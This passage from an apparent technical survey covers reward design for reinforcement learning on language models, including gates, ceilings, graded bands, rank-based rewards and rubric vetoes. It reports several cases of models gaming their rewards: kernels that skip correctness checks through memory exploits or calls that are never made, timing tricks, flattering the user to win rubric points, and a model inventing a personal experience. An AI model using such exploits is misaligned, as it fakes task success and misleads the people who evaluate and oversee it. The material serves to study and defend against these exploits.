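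Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside analysts could not confirm them, and according to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels pointed to a flaw in the evaluation code. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, which gated the reward.

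Lange, Sun and colleagues at the company later measured the effect of such flaws in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). A new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's check had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

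Some of these kernels were mathematically correct. One kind of flawed task applied the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, and then took the mean. Probabilities sum to one, so the mean of $n$ of them is always $1/n$, and a program that returns this constant without reading its input is correct and extremely fast. No correctness check can reject it, so the benchmark's designers have to change the task.

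### What an exploit is worth

A simple calculation shows how a gate and a ceiling work together. Suppose an honest program passes the correctness check 90% of the time and runs 1.3 times as fast as the reference. An exploit passes only 5% of the time but reports a 100-fold speed-up. If the reward is the speed-up, the expected rewards are:

| Reward design | Honest program | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
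| No gate, no ceiling | 1.3 | 100 |
| Ceiling of 3 only | 1.3 | 3 |
| Gate only | 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Gate and ceiling | 1.17 | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 |

The honest program earns more reward than the exploit only with both the gate and the ceiling. The exploit is rarely rewarded because of the gate, and the ceiling limits its reward when the check misses it. With the gate alone, the exploit is the better choice if it passes the check more than 1.2% of the time. Adding the ceiling raises that threshold to 39%.

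No reasonable ceiling helps against an exploit that always passes the check, so the designer has to repair the check itself. Even with a ceiling of 1.3, which would remove any reason to write programs faster than the honest one, the exploit would receive 1.3 and the honest program 1.17.

GRPO changes the calculation because dividing by the standard deviation already limits the advantages. Take a group of eight with six honest programs that pass, one that fails, and an exploit that passes:

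| Program | Advantage without ceiling | Advantage with ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit that passes | +2.65 | +2.19 |
| Honest program that passes | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| Honest program that fails | −0.41 | −1.79 |

The ceiling hardly reduces the exploit's advantage when the exploit succeeds. The exploit fails 19 times out of 20, and its advantage is then −1.73, so on average GRPO discourages it even without a ceiling. The ceiling mainly benefits the honest programs. Without it, a working program gets almost as low an advantage as a broken one whenever the group contains a false speed-up.

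The expected rewards are a better guide for algorithms that subtract a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues use such an algorithm with a gate and a ceiling of 3. They chose this ceiling because their models rarely exceeded a threefold speed-up and because it limits the effect of occasional timing errors, which can make even a program that doesn't cheat appear faster than it is. *AMDKernelVault* gives similar reasons for its ceiling and reports that the exact value made little difference.

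### Repairing the check

A check can fail because it tests for a sign of the right behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. AutoTriton's training gave no reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. The model learned to write a kernel with the marker and never call it. When Liu and colleagues tested the released model, about 10% of its outputs on the first level of KernelBench were exploits. Their own check records which kernels run and rejects a program that runs none.

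Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* and *CUDA-L1* (2025), another project that trained a model to write faster kernels, describe several other failures. The table lists each failure with a repair, and some of the repairs follow directly from the failure.

| How a program passes wrongly | Repair |
|---|---|
| It computes nothing, and the check reads the reference's output left in memory | Clear the memory before the program runs |
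| It does the work where the timer does not measure it | Wait for all work on the GPU before stopping the timer |
| It returns a promise to compute the result later | Require a finished result with memory allocated to it |
| It stores earlier results and returns them | Use new inputs for every timed run |
| It works only for the tested kind of input | Vary the sizes and distributions of inputs |
| It makes the task smaller | Fix the task's settings outside the program |

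Another check compares a kernel's reported time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the usual precision for AI, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the reported time is shorter, the kernel cannot have done the work. The check gives that result a reward of 0, so it handles false speed-ups better than a ceiling of 3, which would still allow a reward of 3. However, it misses exploits that produce a believable speed-up.

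Fixed rules miss exploits nobody has thought of, so some projects add a language model as a reviewer. Tehrani and colleagues combine one with automatic code analysis. Shetty and Jain (2025) use GPT-5 to review program changes that have already passed the correctness and speed tests of GSO, a software optimisation benchmark. The reviewer compares each change with an expert's solution, and its verdict is the majority vote of several reviews. But if the reviewer's verdict becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes.

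Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting any output with a high score. The fastest programs deserve the closest inspection because selecting for speed also selects for false speed-ups. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies this approach to Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, it starts with the fastest kernel marked as correct. If a reviewer finds an exploit or only PyTorch code, it rejects that kernel and tries the next fastest, until one is acceptable.

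## Combining a verifier with a graded score

A gate gives every failed answer the same reward, so training learns nothing from the differences between failures. Another design grades the failures too, but keeps them in a separate range. A verifier sorts the answers into right and wrong, and a graded score ranks them within each class. Wrong answers might earn 0 to 0.2, for example, and right ones 0.8 to 1. With correctness $c$ (1 or 0) and a graded score $s$ between 0 and 1, this reward is

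$$r = 0.8\,c + 0.2\,s$$

These bands are a weighted sum. Scaling a reward has no effect in GRPO, so this one is equivalent to $c + 0.25\,s$. More generally, $\alpha c + (1-\alpha)s$ puts wrong answers between 0 and $1-\alpha$ and right ones between $\alpha$ and 1, so the ranges don't overlap when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses this kind of blend to train models that answer questions about images, with a weighted list of criteria as the graded score.

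### Six answers under three rewards

Suppose a group contains two right answers and four wrong ones. The table shows each answer's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. The plain sum is $c + s$, and the gate gives that sum only to right answers.

| Answer | $c$ | $s$ | Plain sum | Gate | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 (+0.56) | 1.2 (+0.90) | 0.84 (+1.21) |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 (+1.64) | 1.9 (+1.82) | 0.98 (+1.56) |
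| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 (+0.26) | 0 (−0.68) | 0.20 (−0.42) |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 (−0.05) | 0 (−0.68) | 0.16 (−0.53) |
| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 (−1.13) | 0 (−0.68) | 0.02 (−0.88) |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 (−1.28) | 0 (−0.68) | 0 (−0.93) |
| Mean | | | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

All three rewards rank both right answers above every wrong one. But under the plain sum, the wrong answer C scores above the mean, so training makes it more likely. Training with the gate or the bands makes all four wrong answers less likely.

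The bands can still allow a wrong answer to be reinforced. If one answer in eight is right and earns 0.8, one wrong answer earns 0.2 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125, so the wrong answer that scored above it is reinforced. Narrower bands, of 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1, would prevent this.

Now suppose the six answers have the same graded scores but are all right, or all wrong.

| Group and reward | A | B | C | D | E | F |
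|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right, any of the three rewards | −0.73 | +0.98 | +1.22 | +0.73 | −0.98 | −1.22 |
| All wrong, plain sum or bands | −0.73 | +0.98 | +1.22 | +0.73 | −0.98 | −1.22 |
| All wrong, gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every answer in a group is wrong, the bands give the same advantages as the plain sum, even if they are a thousandth as wide. With the gate, the policy learns nothing from such a group but can't be misled by it. The bands reinforce whatever the graded score measures, which could be sound reasoning or just brevity. If the policy rarely solves a prompt, most groups for that prompt are all wrong, so with the bands most of the updates come from the graded score.

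The width of the band matters again if we skip the division by the standard deviation, or divide by the same number for every group in the batch. Before division, the advantages in the all-wrong group lie between −0.1 and +0.1, while B's advantage in the mixed group is +0.61.

Separate ranges rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, but they can still give a higher average reward to a strategy that is correct less often. In the hard problem from the discussion of length rewards, a long attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a short one 5%. If $s$ is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, the average reward is 0.16 for the long attempt and 0.24 for the short one, so the policy should learn to give short answers, which are wrong 95% of the time.

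### HERO

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested bands on mathematics problems at Meta. Their method, HERO, takes its graded score from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. Its scores have no fixed range, so HERO rescales them separately for the answers that the verifier accepts and those it rejects:

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if rejected} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if accepted} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

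Here $x$ is the raw score, and the minimum and maximum are over answers of the same class in the same group. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the setting for problems that are easy to verify, rejected answers get rewards from −0.05 to 0.05 and accepted answers get rewards from 0.95 to 1.05.

In the mixed group above, HERO would give A and B advantages of +1.30 and +1.51, and the wrong answers advantages between −0.59 and −0.80. A binary reward would give both correct answers +1.41 and every wrong answer −0.71. The reward model therefore changes the advantages little in mixed groups, and mostly affects groups where the verifier scores every answer the same.

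Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning in groups of eight on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, then on two whose answers GPT-4o had to judge. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% and 47.1%.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
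|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4%, 54.6% | 58.3%, 57.1% | 62.0%, 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | 55.1%, 53.7% | 47.4%, 54.2% | 56.8%, 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1%, 54.0% | 56.1%, 58.9% | 58.8%, 64.1% |

HERO did best in every row. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, it beat the better of the two alternatives by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The largest lead, 66.3% against 57.1%, depends partly on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 problems that the model answered once each. Tao and colleagues selected the "hard to verify" training set by generating solutions and keeping problems where the verifier rejected the answer, so it may also contain many problems that are simply hard to solve.

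**Grading failures or successes.** One HERO experiment comes close to comparing a gate with bands. On the easily checked benchmarks, the verifier alone scored 58.3% and full HERO scored 62.0%. Grading only the wrong answers, with a flat reward for right ones, scored 61.4%. Grading only the right answers, which amounts to a gate on the reward model's score, appears to have scored 59.4%. Most of HERO's gain over the verifier therefore came from ranking wrong answers, at least with a reward model trained to judge mathematics. Yang's physics bonuses, however, mostly reordered wrong answers and seem to have done harm.

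Tao and colleagues also added the two rewards directly, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier. These versions scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks and about 61% on HardVerify-Math, where HERO scored 73.2%. Bands are equivalent to a weighted sum only when the score is bounded. The paper describes no rescaling for this comparison, and in another experiment the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 during training. If the scores were left raw, a wrong answer that scored more than 9 points above a correct one would earn the higher total reward, even with a weight of 0.9 on the verifier. A sum with a bounded score would have been a fairer test.

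HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores are more spread out. This weight cancels out if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Yet removing it lowered the scores from 62.0% to 60.8% and, on HardVerify-Math, from 73.2% to 69.4%. The paper leaves unclear whether the software did this division. If it did, these differences are noise. If it didn't, they may be real, and HERO's narrow bands would also limit the reward model's influence on groups where every answer is wrong.

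### How far to trust each judge

When the policy was trained on the hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150, while the average reward climbed above 40. (The 79.6% that Tao and colleagues report on MATH-500 for this baseline must therefore come from an earlier checkpoint or a different run.) HERO relies on the same reward model when the verifier rejects a whole group, so the policy could learn to exploit it in those groups too. Groups with at least one accepted answer counteract this, but only while the policy still produces such answers.

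In the median mixed group, the reward model had a 92% chance of scoring an answer the verifier accepted above one it rejected. In 13.7% of mixed groups, that chance was between 40% and 60%, which is close to random guessing. All-wrong groups have no accepted answers to compare, so the reward model's reliability is unknown in the groups where HERO depends on it most.

The verifier also makes mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to verify, one common checking program accepted only 10% of the correct answers, and the best accepted 68%. When Tao and colleagues counted any reward model score of at least 1 as a pass, the model passed 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Bands only partly correct the verifier's mistakes. In a mixed group, a correct answer that the verifier rejects earns at most 0.05 and is still discouraged. It can be reinforced only if the verifier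 rejects every other answer too.

A more lenient verifier does not always help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared a default verifier with a stricter one as the reward in twelve pairs of training runs on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The two rewards produced almost equally accurate models when the default verifier graded the answers. When the strict verifier graded them, two of the runs trained with the default verifier scored 55 and 63 points lower than their counterparts, while the other ten pairs differed by less than 8 points. Those two policies had apparently drifted towards answers that only the default verifier accepted.

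### Ranks instead of scores

Replacing scores with ranks also solves the problem of an unbounded reward model. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, sort the answers in a group and add a bonus that depends only on an answer's rank $k$ among $K$ ranks, where 1 is best:

$$r = c + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{K}{k} - 1\right)$$

The bonus never exceeds $\tau$. With six ranks, it is 1.00, 0.96, 0.76, 0.46, 0.20 and 0 times $\tau$, from first place to last. The largest gap is between third and fourth, and the curve barely separates first from second, although Niu and colleagues describe it as a strong boost for the top answers.

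The sorting puts right answers ahead of wrong ones. It ranks right answers from shortest to longest and uses the reward model's score only to order those of similar length. It ranks wrong answers by the reward model's score alone. The trained models used fewer tokens than those from any competing method, as one would expect when brevity has priority over the reward model's score.

Niu and colleagues also tried spacing the rewards evenly from 1 to 0 by rank, without a separate reward for correctness. This did slightly worse on problems with checkable answers, possibly because even spacing puts the answers in the correct order but leaves too small a gap between right and wrong ones. In the group of six, the right answers B and A earn 1 and 0.8, and the wrong answer C earns 0.6. The mean is 0.5, so C is still reinforced.

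The method also limits advantages directly, with a chosen floor for right answers and a chosen ceiling for wrong ones. The floor addresses a problem with gates and bands, which both strongly discourage the lowest-ranked right answer when every answer in the group is right. A ceiling of 0 would be a useful compromise between a gate and bands, because it could teach the policy which failures to avoid most without directly reinforcing any wrong answer.

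*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranks only the answers that a verifier has accepted. A judge reads them together and sorts them into tiers, and each answer scores the share of the others that it beats, with a tie counting as half. If one answer beats two tied answers, and both of those beat a fourth, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the mean score gives the reward adjustments, here 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Because they add up to zero, the adjustments don't change the average reward of the accepted answers. With fewer than two accepted answers, the adjustment is zero.

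### Rubrics with vetoes

Many tasks have no verifier, so designers often score answers with a rubric. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can then miss a critical criterion and make up the loss by meeting easier ones. Suppose a medical answer earns 5 points for warning of a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points for each of five easy criteria, such as a clear layout. An answer that omits the warning but meets all the easy criteria scores 10 out of 15, while one that includes the warning and meets two easy criteria scores 9.

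One alternative in the paper groups criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them. A veto is stricter. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole rubric score by the results of several pass-or-fail checks for reward hacking:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r_{\text{rubric}} \times v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_m$$

Each $v$ is 1 if the answer passes that check and 0 if it fails, so failing one check removes all the reward. This is a validity gate with several conditions.

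Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used vetoes in a system with more than 10,000 rubrics. They developed one of them from early training runs:

1. They looked for answers with unusually high rewards.
2. They identified recurring tricks, which included praising the user's question and praising the answer itself.
3. They wrote a check for these tricks and gave any answer that used them a reward of zero in later training.

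They report that the check prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for training without it.

Their system also gives diminishing returns for excelling on one criterion. The paper includes no formula, but a square root illustrates the effect. Scores of 1.0 and 0.2 on two criteria have the same sum as 0.6 and 0.6. With square roots, the first pair adds up to 1.45 and the second to 1.55, so the balanced answer earns more. Another part of the system does roughly the opposite and enlarges differences between high scores, so that good answers remain distinguishable during training. Huang and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

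Training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples raised its average score over seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. The benchmarks mostly test writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions. More than a third of the gain came from a 13-point rise on Judgemark. The model's score on LiveCodeBench fell by 4.3 points.

One of their published examples shows how much a rubric can leave out. The rubric calls for a plain, restrained style and grounded realism. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model answered that it was an AI without personal experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache". That line isn't plain, and nothing in the rubric requires the story to be true. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly found that even a strong model applying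 the rubric can favour answers that judges without the rubric consider worse overall.

Vetoes also make mistakes in the rubric more harmful, because one badly written condition can reject excellent answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models write a checklist independently and keeps the items that most of them include. It then tests the reference answer against every essential item, because an item that the reference answer fails is wrong or unnecessary.

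*SEVA* (2026) deliberately gives some wrong answers more reward than some correct ones. It trains a model to check whether sources support a claim, and rewards the reasoning as well as the final label. A correct label with good reasoning gets about 1.13, a wrong label with good reasoning 0.63, and a correct label with poor reasoning 0.28. *SEVA* argues that a binary reward reinforces lucky guesses, which are common when there are only a few possible labels. But this design relies on the reasoning score even more than bands do, because a policy that learns to write persuasive reasoning gets more than twice as much reward for a wrong label as it would for a correct label with poor reasoning.

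### Changing the reward during training

A designer could also use a graded score early, when success is rare, and a binary reward later. Sahoo tested this on GSM8K by shifting the weight linearly from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run. Shifting in either direction gave the same final accuracy, which was lower than with the mostly binary reward alone. Sahoo writes in the abstract that the schedules made training faster and more stable, but in the results, the graded reward alone was the most stable of the four setups and the shift from graded to binary was the least stable. The study is too small to settle which schedule is best.

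As with DIVER's shrinking bonus, a linear schedule is less gradual than it looks under GRPO when all the binary rewards in a group are equal. To reduce the graded score's influence gradually, a designer would have to change how advantages are normalised or use the score on fewer and fewer prompts.

Huang and colleagues also changed the reward in stages, but because training on one kind of task lowered scores on another. Training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points each, while training only on instruction-following tasks lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They therefore started with program-based checks and fixed rubrics, then moved to open-ended tasks with rubrics written for each example. They call this a pragmatic fix and do not claim the order is the best one.

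*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the best evidence for changing the type of reward during training, although its graded signal comes from a teacher model instead of a rubric. The method has three steps:

1. Train a larger teacher model with a sparse reward for good final answers.
2. Train a student with 1.7 billion parameters to match the teacher, which gives it a signal at every token.
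3. Train the student with the sparse reward on problems held back from the earlier steps.

With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 75.4% on MATH after the second step and 78.5% after the third; with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, it scored 76.3% and 78.7%. Training the student directly with GRPO reached 75.9%, so matching the teacher added little by itself but made the later sparse reward more effective. The teacher had to learn from the sparse reward first, because students of an untrained teacher did no better than students trained directly. The gain of nearly 3 points therefore required training a much larger model as well.
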